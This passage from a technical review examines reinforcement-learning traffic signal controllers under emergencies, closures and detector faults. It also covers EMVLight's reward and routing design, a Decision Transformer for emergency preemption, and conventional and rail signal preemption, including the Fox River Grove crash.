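|---|---|---|---|---|
| *iLLM-TSC* | Fixed-time | 22.6 | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| | SARL-TSC | 14.3 | 31.0 | 2.2 |
| | ADLight | 18.6 | 17.0 | 0.9 |
| *VLMLight*, Songdo | Fixed-time | 59.7 | 49.5 | 0.8 |
| | UniTSA (learned) | 39.5 | 22.0 | 0.6 |
| *VLMLight*, Yau Ma Tei | Fixed-time | 40.0 | 53.2 | 1.3 |
| | UniTSA (learned) | 10.3 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
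| *VLMLight*, Massy | Fixed-time | 28.2 | 27.8 | 1.0 |
| | UniTSA (learned) | 9.8 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
| *ReasonLight*, Yau Ma Tei | Learned, no images | 11.5 | 13.2 | 1.1 |
| *ReasonLight*, Massy | Learned, no images | 10.8 | 12.3 | 1.1 |

The ratios run from 0.5 to 2.2, so a consistent bias in either direction seems unlikely. In the *VLMLight* test at Yau Ma Tei, emergency vehicles did worse than average under the fixed plan and much better than average under UniTSA. This may be because most of them came from busy approaches, which are served poorly by a plan with equal greens but often by a controller that responds to queues.

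The two papers provide less independent evidence than their number of baselines suggests, because several rows in *ReasonLight* repeat the figures in *VLMLight* exactly. In one row that differs, for the learned controller IntelliLight at Yau Ma Tei, emergency vehicles wait 8.1 seconds in *ReasonLight* and 5.2 in *VLMLight*. This is probably a copying mistake, because the *ReasonLight* figures in that row match those that *VLMLight* gives for another controller at Massy, down to the margins of error.

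The clearest evidence of indifference to emergency vehicles comes from a test with far more of them, though it used max-pressure control rather than a learned controller. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) made 5% of the traffic on a 16-junction network in Hangzhou, China, emergency vehicles, which is roughly 150 given the 2,983 vehicles in the original recording. Under max-pressure, the emergency vehicles waited 21.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.5 seconds for all vehicles in the original recording. When emergency vehicles are numerous and spread around the network, the differences between junction approaches largely cancel out.

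Emergency vehicles waited 24.5 seconds under Advanced-CoLight, the learned baseline in that test. Its average wait of 54.1 seconds for ordinary traffic is not a useful comparison because it comes from a separate test on the original recording. Advanced-CoLight's travel times differ so much between the two tests that the tests may have used differently trained versions.

So these controllers do not prioritize ambulances, but they do not consistently treat them worse than cars either. This is still a poor result for ambulance crews, because their wait depends on which approach to the intersection they use and when they arrive. A good citywide average is little guide to the wait on a particular approach at a particular time.

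### A closed approach

*ReasonLight* simulates a 50-second closure at Yau Ma Tei, during which the learned controller may keep giving green to an approach that cannot release any cars. The simulation enforces a minimum green of 10 seconds and a yellow of 3, so two separate greens for the closed approach would use up at least 26 of the 50 seconds.

The average wait under the learned controller was 20.5 seconds, compared with 11.5 at the same junction in the emergency-vehicle test without a closure. Some of that increase comes from the closure itself, since cars behind a barrier wait whatever the signal does. The average wait also rose under fixed-time control, which doesn't respond to queues, from 40.0 seconds to 55.5. Its phases last 30 seconds, so a 50-second closure can cover an approach's only green in a cycle and leave the queue waiting for the next one.

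The learned controller therefore lost fewer seconds than the fixed plan and remained much faster. But some of its loss was avoidable, because Pang and colleagues' own method, which adds camera images, averaged 16.7 seconds under the same closure.

The waiting times of emergency vehicles are better evidence that the learned controller wasted green time. Their average wait rose from 13.2 seconds to 29.6 under the learned controller but fell slightly under the fixed plan, from 53.2 to 50.7. If the barrier had trapped them, they should have waited longer under both. More likely, they were waiting on other approaches while the learned controller gave green time to the closed one. This assumes that both tests sent the same emergency vehicles at similar times. There were also only a few of these vehicles, so chance could explain much of the difference.

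### Crashes across a network

A crash can affect signals several junctions away, because drivers change route and queues back up. Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control under Incidents*, built T-REX, a simulation framework, to study this. T-REX blocks one or more lanes at random places and times. Drivers may learn of the blockage from the radio, road signs, their phones or the traffic itself, and then decide whether to change route. Drivers who keep their route slow to about 8 km/h as they approach the blockage.

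The tests covered three kinds of learned controller on a synthetic grid and on four networks from Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany. IDQN trains a separate policy for each signal. MPLight uses a single policy based on pressure for all signals, and in FMA2C regional managers set goals for local controllers. The table gives the increase in average travel time when incidents occur under policies trained without them, calculated from the paper's results with and without incidents. The fixed-time column, from separate runs on the same networks, indicates how much delay the incidents cause when the signals do not respond.

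| Network | Signals | Fixed-time | IDQN | MPLight | FMA2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic grid | 16 | 5% | 55% | 21% | 9% |
| Cologne corridor | 3 | 53% | 66% | 76% | 45% |
| Cologne region | 8 | 13% | 78% | 39% | 84% |
| Ingolstadt corridor | 7 | 50% | 151% | 85% | 35% |
| Ingolstadt region | 21 | 5% | 16% | 1% | −1% |

In 11 of the 15 cases, the learned controller's travel time rose by a larger percentage than the fixed plan's. The small changes for MPLight and FMA2C in the Ingolstadt region do not show robustness, because both had already done worse in testing than in training there, by 63% and 41% respectively, before any incident occurred.

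These results also cast doubt on including closures in training as a remedy. Policies trained without incidents often did better in incident tests than policies trained with them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the policies trained with incidents overfitted to where and when the training incidents occurred, and conclude that exposure does not help unless the controller also has explicit information about incidents. A 2019 study they cite, by Rodrigues and Azevedo, did find a benefit from training on incidents, but at a single junction. The same few lanes block repeatedly there, so a policy has much less to learn than on a network where the blockage can be anywhere.

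Letting controllers keep learning after incidents began also had drawbacks. When IDQN continued training on the grid, average travel time rose from about 150 seconds to nearly 400 before it gradually and unevenly improved. FMA2C adapted better in the Ingolstadt region, where it settled at about 303 seconds, compared with 334 for a simple rule that serves the phase with the most approaching vehicles. A city that relied on this kind of adaptation would have to accept longer travel times at first, and most crashes are over long before a controller has had dozens of simulated hours to learn from them.

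### Unfamiliar demand

A surge in traffic is an easier problem than a closure, because a green light still clears a queue in the usual way. The measurements mean the same thing as they did in training, although they may be higher than any in the training data.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) compares a learned controller with well-tuned actuated control at a single junction. The learned controller reduced delay by 11 to 31%, depending on the movement. Training on several patterns of origins and destinations made it more robust, so that it outperformed actuated control even when demand was very different from anything in training. Varied training therefore seems to work for changes in demand, although it was unreliable for crashes.

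Learned controllers can perform poorly when their training lacks that variety. Zou and colleagues trained five of them on one simulated network with randomly generated traffic, then tested them on recordings from two Chinese cities without retraining. One Hangzhou recording has sharp peaks, with an average of 581 arrivals every five minutes and a maximum of 1,145. The average travel time there was 409 seconds under fixed-time control and 425 to 535 seconds under four of the five learned controllers. Under the fifth it was 348 seconds, about the same as under max-pressure control.

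This test changed the roads as well as the demand, so the surge may not be the only cause of the poor results. The learned controllers also did badly on the steadier recordings. They beat the traditional methods when they were trained and tested on the same recordings, which is how most papers evaluate them.

### Lost and noisy data

In *iLLM-TSC*, Pang and colleagues simulate a bad connection that loses 20% of the data. If each movement's data travels in its own message, the chance that all eight messages arrive is $0.8^8$, or about 17%. The controller then makes about five out of six decisions with at least one movement reading zero.

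The noise added to the remaining data has a standard deviation of 0.1 for every measurement. If the measurements are in their natural units, noise of this size makes no practical difference to a queue of eight cars, but it can make a lane that is 30% full look 20% or 40% full. Average waits, in seconds, changed as follows.

| Controller | Ordinary vehicles | Emergency vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| SOTL (simple rules) | 19.8 → 21.3 | 21.0 → 23.8 |
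| ADLight | 18.6 → 20.6 | 17.0 → 22.0 |
| EMVLight | 17.4 → 21.1 | 10.0 → 13.0 |
| SARL-TSC | 14.3 → 18.8 | 31.0 → 36.0 |

SARL-TSC's time for ordinary vehicles rose the most, by 4.5 seconds or 31%, even though its designers built it to withstand impaired observations. It was still the fastest of the four. All three learned controllers also remained faster than the fixed plan, which needs no data and stays at 22.6 seconds however bad the connection is. EMVLight, the only one of the three whose reward includes emergency vehicles, kept most of its advantage for those vehicles but lost its lead over ADLight for all others.

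A dead detector can mislead the controller for weeks, while a lost message affects only one decision. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) simulated dead detectors on ten networks, along with noise and detectors that cover only a short stretch of road. Each lane's detector failed with a probability between 5 and 70%, and a failed detector read zero for the whole hour. The paper cites a seven-month study of 2,263 motorway detectors in which 25% reported no data and the others missed 29% of their measurements on average, so a 20% loss is not an extreme assumption.

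Of the three problems, failed detectors caused the smallest median increase in travel time. One reason may be that a phase usually serves several lanes. If it serves four and each detector has a 20% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is 0.16%, so the phase rarely looks empty. But a left-turn phase with a single lane has a 20% chance of looking empty for the entire hour, and the delay to drivers stuck there would barely change the average travel time.

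Short detection zones did the most harm. At 7.5 metres per car, a 10-metre zone covers little more than the first car, so a queue of two looks much like a queue of 20. Any scheme that relies on the same detectors to find an ambulance would not detect one further back in the queue.

Al Rafi and colleagues tried several methods of compensating for corrupted readings. Estimating the true readings from the corrupted ones worked best on average, but when detectors failed, even the best method often left traffic worse off than making no correction. Each setting had only one training run, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The worst results were mostly on congested networks, where a wrong green delays more vehicles.

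## Adding emergency vehicles to the reward and the state

One way to make the controller in these tests respond to ambulances is to add emergency vehicles to the state and the reward, then train it again. In simulations, this shortened emergency trips by 7 to 42% compared with the best alternatives tested, and often slightly improved other traffic too. But the time saved depends heavily on how the simulator models an ambulance getting through a queue, and the new inputs and rewards don't help with other kinds of rare event.

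### EMVLight's state and reward

*EMVLight* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that chooses both the signals and the emergency vehicle's route. A longer version, also called *EMVLight* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), adds a model of how other drivers make room. Each junction has its own policy, which picks one of eight phases every five seconds.

The state starts with the number of vehicles on every lane entering and leaving the junction. The designers added the emergency vehicle's distance on each approach (−1 where there is none), the estimated travel time from the junction to the vehicle's destination, and the next *link* on its route, where a link is a one-way stretch of road between two junctions. Each policy also receives the states of neighbouring junctions, so it has the data to determine whether the vehicle is heading directly for the policy's own junction, heading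 there through a neighbouring one, or not heading there at all.

The reward has a separate case for each of these situations:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the vehicle is approaching junction } i \\ -0.5\,P_i - 0.5\,D_i & \text{if junction } i \text{ comes next on the route} \\ -P_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$P_i$ is the pressure at junction $i$, and $D_i$ is the average density on the link that the emergency vehicle will use to reach it. A full lane has a density of 1.

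EMVLight calculates pressure slightly differently from max-pressure control. It starts with the density of an incoming lane, subtracts the average density of each link the lane feeds, and takes the absolute value. In the paper's example, one car stands in a lane with room for five, and the lane feeds two links. One link has lanes with 1 and 2 cars, and the other has lanes with 3 and 0, so each link is 30% full on average. The lane's pressure is |0.2 − 0.3 − 0.3| = 0.4. Averaging over all incoming lanes gives a junction pressure of 0.31.

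Suppose the next junction on the route has a pressure of 0.31 and the link leading to it is 70% full. Its reward is −0.5 × 0.31 − 0.5 × 0.7, or about −0.51. If it lets enough cars out to leave the link 20% full, and its pressure stays the same, the reward rises to about −0.26. The junction can earn a higher reward by clearing cars from the link before the emergency vehicle arrives.

At the junction the vehicle is approaching, the penalty of 1 is the same whichever phase is green, and it ends only when the vehicle has passed. The reward then returns to −0.31 in this example, so getting the vehicle through one step earlier raises the total reward by about 0.69. Until then, the junction's other queues don't affect its own reward, so the designer doesn't need a weight that grows with them. A long queue still raises the pressure once the vehicle has gone.

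Each 20-minute training run on the test grid includes one emergency vehicle, or one per 240 steps. That is at least six times the rate on Route 1, but the oversampling shouldn't bias the policy when no emergency vehicle is present, because the state shows whether there is one.

### Routing and shared rewards

Before the emergency vehicle sets out, a standard shortest-path method (Dijkstra's algorithm) finds the fastest route from every junction to the destination. Each junction stores its estimated time to the destination and the neighbour that comes next. It then keeps the estimate current using only its neighbours' values:

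$$\text{ETA}_i \leftarrow \min_j \left( T_{ij} + \text{ETA}_j \right)$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the current travel time on the link from $i$ to $j$. Suppose the vehicle can go from junction $i$ to A, which is 20 seconds away and 60 seconds from the destination, or to B, which is 25 seconds away and 50 from the destination. The route through B takes 75 seconds and the route through A takes 80, so the vehicle goes to B. If the link to B then fills with cars and takes 45 seconds, the route through A becomes faster.

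No junction needs a map of the whole network, which keeps the calculation small. But information moves only one junction per update, so a new jam six junctions ahead takes several updates to affect the choice of route. To avoid confusing the driver, the system gives a new instruction at most once per link, when the vehicle is halfway along it.

The junctions also share rewards during training. Each policy learns from its own reward plus a discounted share of everyone else's:

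$$\tilde r_i = \sum_{d} \alpha^{d} \sum_{j:\, d(i,j) = d} r_j$$

Here $d(i,j)$ is the number of links between junctions $i$ and $j$, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a neighbour's penalty of 1 counts as 0.5, and the same penalty two junctions away counts as 0.25. When a junction lets the emergency vehicle through, its own penalty ends, but the next junction's begins, and half of that counts against the first. The first junction would therefore gain less from clearing its own approach if the released cars then blocked the vehicle further on.

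While a single emergency vehicle is travelling through the network, exactly one junction receives the penalty at each step. The penalties therefore add up to the number of steps in the trip, about 40 for a trip of 200 seconds. Junctions need the shared rewards only in training. In operation, each policy uses its own state, its neighbours' states and their most recent phase probabilities.

### How much EMVLight gains

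Su and colleagues tested the 2022 version on a made-up grid and on simulated parts of Manhattan and Hangzhou. They compared it with ten combinations of existing methods, all of which included a form of preemption that extended green lights for the emergency vehicle. The combinations differed in whether the route could change during the trip and in how the signals handled other traffic. The table compares EMVLight with the best combination in each column. The grid results are averages over four traffic patterns.

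| Network | Junctions | Emergency vehicle's trip (s) | Average trip, all vehicles (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, no extra road space | 25 | 215 → 190 (−12%) | 342 → 324 (−5%) |
| Grid, extra space on some links | 25 | 205 → 156 (−24%) | 349 → 326 (−7%) |
| Manhattan | 48 | 501 → 293 (−42%) | 855 → 782 (−9%) |
| Hangzhou | 16 | 320 → 195 (−39%) | 366 → 331 (−9%) |

The extra road space consists of shoulders, parking lanes and bike lanes that drivers can pull into. In the simulation, the emergency vehicle travels at full speed on a link if the other vehicles can all fit outside one lane's worth of space:

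$$n \le k + C - \frac{k}{l}$$

where $n$ is the number of vehicles on the link, $k$ its normal capacity, $C$ the extra space and $l$ the number of lanes. Take a two-lane link with room for 40 cars and extra space for 8. With 28 cars on it, the emergency vehicle drives at full speed. With 29, it slows to the speed of the traffic.

EMVLight is well suited to this rule because it rewards the next junction for reducing the number of cars on the link. On the Hangzhou network, it chose a longer route than the max-pressure combinations, but the emergency vehicle had a clear lane for more than half the way. With max-pressure signals and a route that could change, the vehicle had a clear lane on one link out of six.

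Real drivers don't all pull over at once when the count falls from 29 to 28. The extra space alone doubled EMVLight's advantage on the grid, from 12% to 24%. The 2021 version, which had no emergency lanes, cut the trip through the same part of Manhattan by 10%, from 436 to 392 seconds. The 42% figure therefore depends as much on the emergency-lane model as on the signals, and 10 to 12% is a safer estimate of what the signals and routing achieve without it.

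Su and colleagues also removed parts of the reward in the 2021 version to find out which ones mattered. On the grid, the emergency trip took 199 seconds with all three cases of the reward. It took 320 seconds when the junction the vehicle was approaching used the ordinary reward instead, and 289 when the one after it did. A much simpler combination of fixed-time signals, extended greens and an updated route took only 230.

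The policies that took 320 seconds still received the vehicle's distance and estimated travel time, which supports the earlier point that the input needs a matching reward. The 289-second result shows that preparing the road ahead matters a lot. When only the junction the vehicle was approaching had a special reward, the learned system was slower than the simple combination. In Hangzhou, the 2022 version without the next-junction reward took 312 seconds, about the same as the best comparison.

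Each test map has one marked start and one destination for the emergency vehicle, so the results don't show how well the policies handle a call elsewhere. The tests also include only one emergency vehicle at a time. If two approached the same junction on conflicting roads, the reward as written would be −1 until both had left, with nothing to indicate which should go first. If one vehicle were approaching a junction that came next on another's route, two of the three cases would apply at once. Su and colleagues list the multiple-vehicle problem as future work and say that it needs ethical as well as technical discussion.

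### Learning the roles

EMVLight's designers defined three possible roles for a junction in advance. *Role-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Coordinated Emergency Traffic Control* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RMTC, a framework that infers roles instead. RMTC represents traffic lights, emergency vehicles and ordinary vehicles as points in a graph, whose connections record how they relate in space and over time. One model uses the graph to infer the current role of each light and each ordinary vehicle, and the policies then act according to those roles.

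Learned roles could remove a limitation of EMVLight's reward, which gives a special role only to the junction the emergency vehicle is approaching and the one after it. A junction two or three links further on, or on a parallel street that could take diverted cars, may also be able to help. With learned roles, nobody has to identify these junctions beforehand.

RMTC also guides the vehicles. Cheng and colleagues argue that controlling only the lights leaves both emergency and ordinary vehicles open to delay. In four public traffic scenarios, they found that RMTC reduced emergency travel time significantly compared with existing signal controllers while keeping ordinary traffic efficient. But because RMTC can direct ordinary cars away from the ambulance's route, it should beat a system that controls only the lights even if its signal decisions are no better. On a real street, that advantage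 would depend on how many drivers followed the instructions.

*Urban Emergency Rescue Based on Multi-Agent Collaborative Learning* (2025) likewise trains fire engines and traffic lights together. Its objective is to minimise the total losses from the emergencies, which is closer to what a fire service cares about than travel time. With this objective, a minute's delay can count for more at one fire than at another, but the designer must estimate how quickly each fire causes damage.

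### Letting a dispatcher set the priority

In EMVLight, the balance between the emergency vehicle and other traffic is fixed once training ends. Haoran Su, the lead author of both EMVLight papers, later worked on a method that leaves the balance adjustable. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (Su, Deng and Sun, 2026) uses a Decision Transformer, which is similar to the networks behind language models and predicts the next action from a sequence of earlier ones.

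The network learns from recordings, without trial and error. Su and colleagues recorded 5,000 simulated emergency trips. In 70% of them, the signals followed a greedy rule that always turns the emergency vehicle's light green immediately. Another 15% used random signals, and the last 15% used the greedy rule with 30% of its choices replaced by random ones. For every step, they calculated the *return*, the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the trip. The network learned to predict the recorded phase from the return, the traffic and the previous phases, looking back over 30 steps.

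In operation, a dispatcher enters a target return, and the network chooses signal phases that accompanied such a return in the recordings. After each step, the system subtracts the reward just earned from the target. If the target is 0 and the first step earns −2, the target for the rest of the trip becomes 2.

The reward at each step is

$$r_t = 1.0\,\Delta d_t - 0.01 \sum_v q_v(t) + 10 \cdot [\text{arrived}]$$

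where $\Delta d_t$ is the distance the emergency vehicle covered in metres, $q_v$ is the number of vehicles queuing at junction $v$, and the last term is a bonus of 10 on arrival. At the top speed of 15 metres per second, a five-second step earns 75 points for progress. The queue penalty is typically 0.5 to 3 points, which corresponds to 50 to 300 queuing vehicles. The simulated network of 16 junctions has room for about 2,160 vehicles. If every one of them were stuck in a queue, the penalty would be 21.6, and the emergency vehicle could make up for it by moving 22 metres. The arrival bonus is worth ten metres of driving.

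Progress makes up most of the reward at each step, but it does little to reward speed over a whole trip. Rewards are not discounted, so a 1,800-metre route earns 1,800 points for progress whether it takes two minutes or ten. The total rewards for two completed trips on the same route therefore differ only in their queue penalties. If queues are similar, the slower trip has a larger total penalty because the penalty applies for more steps.

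The formula also conflicts with the reported returns. A completed trip should score several hundred points or more, but Su and colleagues report returns ranging from −1,500 for random signals to −200 for the greedy rule. Perhaps their program measures distance in another unit. Either way, readers can't use the published weights to translate a target of 100 or −400 into metres and queues.

### What the target does

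The table shows results on the 16-junction grid, averaged over 100 trips. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned by trial and error in the simulator.

| Controller | Emergency vehicle's trip (s) | Delay per other vehicle (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time with preemption | 142.3 | 12.4 |
| Max-pressure | 118.7 | 11.9 |
| Greedy preemption | 98.7 | 18.6 |
| PPO | 95.2 | 13.8 |
| Decision Transformer, target 100 | 72.4 | 16.8 |
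| Decision Transformer, target 0 | 88.6 | 11.3 |
| Decision Transformer, target −100 | 108.7 | 8.2 |
| Decision Transformer, target −400 | 138.2 | 5.4 |

The headline improvement of 37.7% is for a target of 0 compared with fixed-time control. The improvement is 7% over PPO and 10% over greedy preemption, though greedy preemption delays other vehicles much more.

Raising the target from −400 to −200 shortens the emergency vehicle's trip by 13.7 seconds and delays each of roughly 2,100 other vehicles by 1.3 seconds, or about 200 vehicle-seconds of delay for each second saved. Raising it from 0 to 100 causes about 600 vehicle-seconds of delay for each second saved. The dispatcher is therefore still choosing a weight for the ambulance, but can choose a different one for each call. Su and colleagues suggest a target of 100 for a cardiac arrest and −200 for a transfer that isn't urgent.

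With a target of 0, vehicles on neighbouring cross streets lost 13.8 to 16.2 seconds each, compared with 8.2 to 10.4 seconds for those at junctions along the emergency route. If most ambulances leave from the same hospital, the same streets will have the longer delays every day.

The low-delay end of the table is hard to explain. With a target of −400, other vehicles lose less than half as much time as under max-pressure control, which is designed to keep ordinary traffic moving. Yet the network learned only from recordings of the greedy rule, random signals and a mixture of the two. The greedy rule was the worst method in the table for other traffic, and random signals are unlikely to be good for it either. Su and colleagues suggest that the network combines the best stretches of different recordings. That might account for the fast emergency trips, but it is less clear why asking for a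 return as low as those in the worst recordings should make the network control ordinary traffic so well.

### Problems with the simulation

The average trip of 88.6 seconds is shorter than the 120 seconds that Su and colleagues give as the minimum without red lights or traffic. They attribute this to differences in route length, and say that 120 seconds corresponds to the average route of six links. This explanation can't be right, because the average actual time can't be lower than the average minimum time.

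The way they chose the routes offers a better explanation. They picked start and end points at random from all pairs at least two links apart. On a four-by-four grid of junctions, the shortest routes between such pairs average about 3.1 links, which takes 62 seconds at full speed. The longest is six links, from corner to corner. An average of 88.6 seconds is then quite possible. But the paper also plots a single trip past seven junctions, or six links, that ends after 87 seconds. This would require an average speed of 20.7 metres per second, well above the simulator's maximum of 15, so at least one of the published figures is wrong.

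The simulator also has no clearance intervals, so phases change instantly. A realistic interval of about five seconds would take up a full decision step. Leaving these intervals out could affect the ranking of methods, because a controller that changes phase often gains more from instant changes than one that changes rarely. Su and colleagues say the ranking isn't affected. They found that controllers ranked similarly in their simulator and in SUMO, a more detailed one, but they compared only four controllers, none of them a Decision Transformer.

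Su and colleagues also tested a constrained version, in which the dispatcher sets a second number as a budget for the queues that the trip may cause. With the strictest budget, emergency trips took 82.4 to 86.3 seconds and other vehicles lost 5.2 to 5.8 seconds. With the loosest, emergency trips took 85.1 to 93.6 seconds and other vehicles lost 8.4 to 14.2 seconds. The strict budget was generally better for everyone, so on these figures a dispatcher would have no reason to relax it. The budgets run from 0 (strict) to −100 (loose), which is puzzling because the total length of a queue can't be negative. Su and colleagues call this test preliminary and did not check how often trips stayed within the budget.

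Learning from recordings is attractive because no half-trained controller has to be tried out on real streets. But emergency trips are so rare that recording 5,000 of them would take 14 months even at the busiest junction on Route 1. The recordings would also cover only the city's existing preemption rule, as no city would run random signals in front of an ambulance. When Su and colleagues trained the network only on trips made under the greedy rule, its emergency trips took 118.5 seconds, compared with 98.7 seconds under the rule itself. In practice, the training data would have to come mainly from a simulator, so the simulator's errors matter as much as they do for EMVLight.

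### What this approach can fix

Adding an event to the state and the reward works for that event, at least in simulation. The evidence is strongest for EMVLight, because tests with parts of its reward removed show where the gain comes from. Pang and colleagues also found shorter emergency waits under EMVLight than under the other learned controllers they ran. EMVLight does better than simple preemption because it acts early, while a rule that responds when the ambulance reaches a detector can't remove the cars already standing on the next link.

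This makes accurate information more important. If a transmitter fails, or an ambulance from another county doesn't have one, all the distances stay at −1 and EMVLight treats the junction as an ordinary one. If the driver turns off the planned route, the system will have emptied the wrong street. The Decision Transformer assumes a route that is fixed and known from the start, so after a detour it would keep coordinating junctions that the vehicle never reaches.

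A city that already has a learned controller would have to retrain it with simulated emergencies. It would then have to test the controller on ordinary traffic again, as well as on emergencies, because the same network handles both.

None of this applies to events that the designer left out. EMVLight estimates the travel time on a link from the number of vehicles there. If a fallen tree blocks a street and drivers stay away, the street looks empty and therefore fast, so the routing may send the ambulance there. The state also doesn't include people who are still on the crossing when the ambulance approaches, and the junction loses another point for every step it waits for them to reach the kerb.

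## Signal preemption: overriding the controller on request

Engineers used signal preemption for emergency vehicles long before anyone trained a signal controller. An approaching emergency vehicle sends a request, and the signal interrupts its normal timing to give that vehicle a green light. Preemption is an *override layer*, a component outside the policy that can replace the phase the policy chose, so the everyday controller needs no information about ambulances and no retraining. Most of the difficulty is timing. A late request leaves a queue in the vehicle's way, and the junction takes some seconds to clear.

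### From the request to the green light

The National Academies' *Preferential Treatment*, a chapter of the second edition of the US signal timing manual, divides preemption into five steps: detection, choice of a transition, the transition itself, a hold, and recovery.

The vehicle carries a device that sends the request, and a receiver passes it to the controller. The common detection technologies fail in different ways.

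| Technology | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared | A strobe on the vehicle flashes at a receiver on the signal | Bends, foliage and bad weather can block the view |
| Wire loop | A transponder under the vehicle passes over a loop in the road | It reports one fixed place, so the arrival time is a guess |
| Radio tag | A roadside reader picks up a transponder | It needs kerbside sites with power and communications |
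| GPS | A computer on the vehicle keeps reporting its position | Satellite reception is poor in some city streets, and closely spaced junctions may get too few updates |

Some systems detect sirens instead. Infrared was still the most widely used method when the chapter appeared, but GPS use was growing. Central systems, which FHWA now promotes, need no special receivers at the junctions because the city's traffic control computer sends the request. San Jose's central system cost about $8 million less than roadside hardware would have, and it covered more junctions.

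If the vehicle's approach is already green, the controller only has to extend the green. Otherwise it ends the conflicting phases, runs their yellow and all-red intervals, and turns the vehicle's approach green. It holds that green until a detector beyond the junction registers the vehicle or a timer runs out. During the hold it can still serve movements that don't conflict with the vehicle's path, which reduces delay.

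Small installation errors can undermine preemption. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Conduct rigorous testing prior to deployment of an emergency preemption system* reports that a signal can stay in preemption indefinitely if a crew parks near a junction with the emitter running. Technicians in Fairfax County, Virginia, and Plano, Texas, had to build their own cut-off switches for some vehicles so that the emitter would turn off when the vehicle stopped.

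### What the controller may cut short

*Part 4F Steady Stop and Go Operation of Traffic Control Signals*, a chapter of the US federal manual on signs and signals, forbids shortening or omitting the clearance interval (the yellow and the all-red that follows it) when preemption begins or ends. The one exception is that if the vehicle's own approach has just turned yellow, the controller may skip the all-red and return that approach to green once the yellow has finished.

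Pedestrians get less protection, because the controller may shorten or drop both the walk signal and the flashing signal during which people finish crossing when it enters preemption. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation adds that a countdown display should go dark then, since its number would no longer be accurate.

These rules determine how early a request must arrive. At the 70-foot junction described earlier, the clearance interval takes 5.2 seconds, in which a fire engine at 40 mph covers about 305 feet. If the controller also had to let a pedestrian finish an 80-foot crossing at the standard 3.5 feet per second, it would need about 23 seconds, or 1,350 feet, of warning, which is beyond the range of many detectors.

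Allowing preemption to cut pedestrian time has a practical purpose, but it moves the risk to whoever is on the crossing. Suppose someone has been walking for five seconds when the request arrives, and traffic gets a green light five seconds later. That person is then only 35 feet into an 80-foot road. The emergency crew may be watching for people on foot, but other drivers who get the green light may not be. Preemption therefore does not help slow pedestrians and can put them in more danger.

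### Priority, and who goes first

Buses usually get a weaker treatment called *priority*. The signal may extend a green or start one early, but it stays coordinated with neighbouring signals. The federal manual bars priority from shortening the time pedestrians need to finish crossing. According to the National Academies, a few bus operators originally used full preemption but largely gave it up because it disrupted traffic so often.

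When several vehicles request preemption at once, the controller follows the ranking given earlier, with trains at the top and buses at the bottom. An ambulance outranks any number of buses or queued cars, so nobody has to choose a weight for it.

The software still has to implement the ranking correctly. Before launching a combined system for buses and emergency vehicles, Virginia's transport department tested it and found that the signal software treated both kinds of request as equal. Engineers then upgraded the software.

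Ranking vehicles by class also doesn't determine which of two vehicles of the same class should get priority. The signals on Route 1 served whichever vehicle requested preemption first, which is easy to program but doesn't account for which patient is sicker.

### Trains

Rail preemption is the signal sequence that clears cars off the tracks before a train arrives. FHWA's manual, the *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), recommends it for traffic signals within 200 feet of a level crossing with flashing lights.

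The sequence begins with the *transfer of right of way*, in which the controller ends any phases that conflict with clearing the tracks. It then gives the road that crosses the tracks a *track clearance* green, which must last long enough for a driver stopped on the tracks to notice it and drive clear. The signal then dwells, holding traffic heading for the tracks at red and serving only other movements until the train has passed. According to the Texas Department of Transportation's *Traffic Signal Phasing*, the signal typically exits preemption by giving the first green to the traffic that crosses the tracks, which has waited longest.

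The railway's equipment has to give enough notice for the slowest version of this sequence:

$$T_{\max} = T_{\text{transfer}} + T_{\text{queue}} + T_{\text{separation}}$$

The first term is the longest possible transfer time, the second is the time the queue needs to clear the tracks, and the third is a margin during which the tracks stay empty before the train arrives. The crossing's lights must flash for at least 20 seconds before a train arrives. If $T_{\max}$ is longer than the crossing's warning, the railway can notify the road signal before the lights start to flash.

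Early notice can make the track clearance green end too soon. Suppose the railway notifies the signal 15 seconds before the crossing lights start, because the transfer can take that long, and the clearance green lasts 12 seconds. If the right phase is already green, the transfer takes no time. The clearance green then ends three seconds before the crossing lights begin to flash, and drivers who are still free to cross can queue on the tracks at a red light. The manual therefore requires the green to continue until the gate is fully down. It also says the controller should be able to restart the clearance at any point, in case a second train follows the first.

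The link between the two systems should also fail safely. An approaching train breaks a circuit that normally carries current, so a cut wire has the same effect, and the signal clears the tracks even though no train is coming.

### Fox River Grove

On 25 October 1995, a commuter train hit a school bus in Fox River Grove, Illinois. The bus had crossed the tracks and stopped at a red light with its rear about three feet into the train's path. Seven of its 35 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Northeast Illinois Regional Commuter Railroad Corporation (METRA) Train* (1996) reconstructs the last half-minute before the crash.

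| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 | The railway equipment notifies the road signal |
| 23 | Preemption begins, with 12 seconds for pedestrians to finish crossing |
| 12 | The pedestrian time ends and the highway gets its yellow |
| 7½ | The yellow ends and the all-red begins |
| 6 | The bus's approach turns green |
| 5 | The train's driver applies the emergency brake |

The times are approximate. The signal was programmed to allow 12 seconds for pedestrians, 4.5 for yellow and 1.5 for all-red, a total of 18 seconds before the bus could get a green light. The railway gave 20 to 24 seconds of warning, which left the bus 2 to 6 seconds. The investigators estimated that a driver takes an average of 2.56 seconds to react to a changing light and that the bus needed 1.8 seconds to pull clear, about 4.4 seconds in total. The full sequence therefore needed at least 22.4 seconds with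 no safety margin, but the railway only had to provide 20. The driver never saw the green light because her passengers had begun shouting and she was looking in the mirror.

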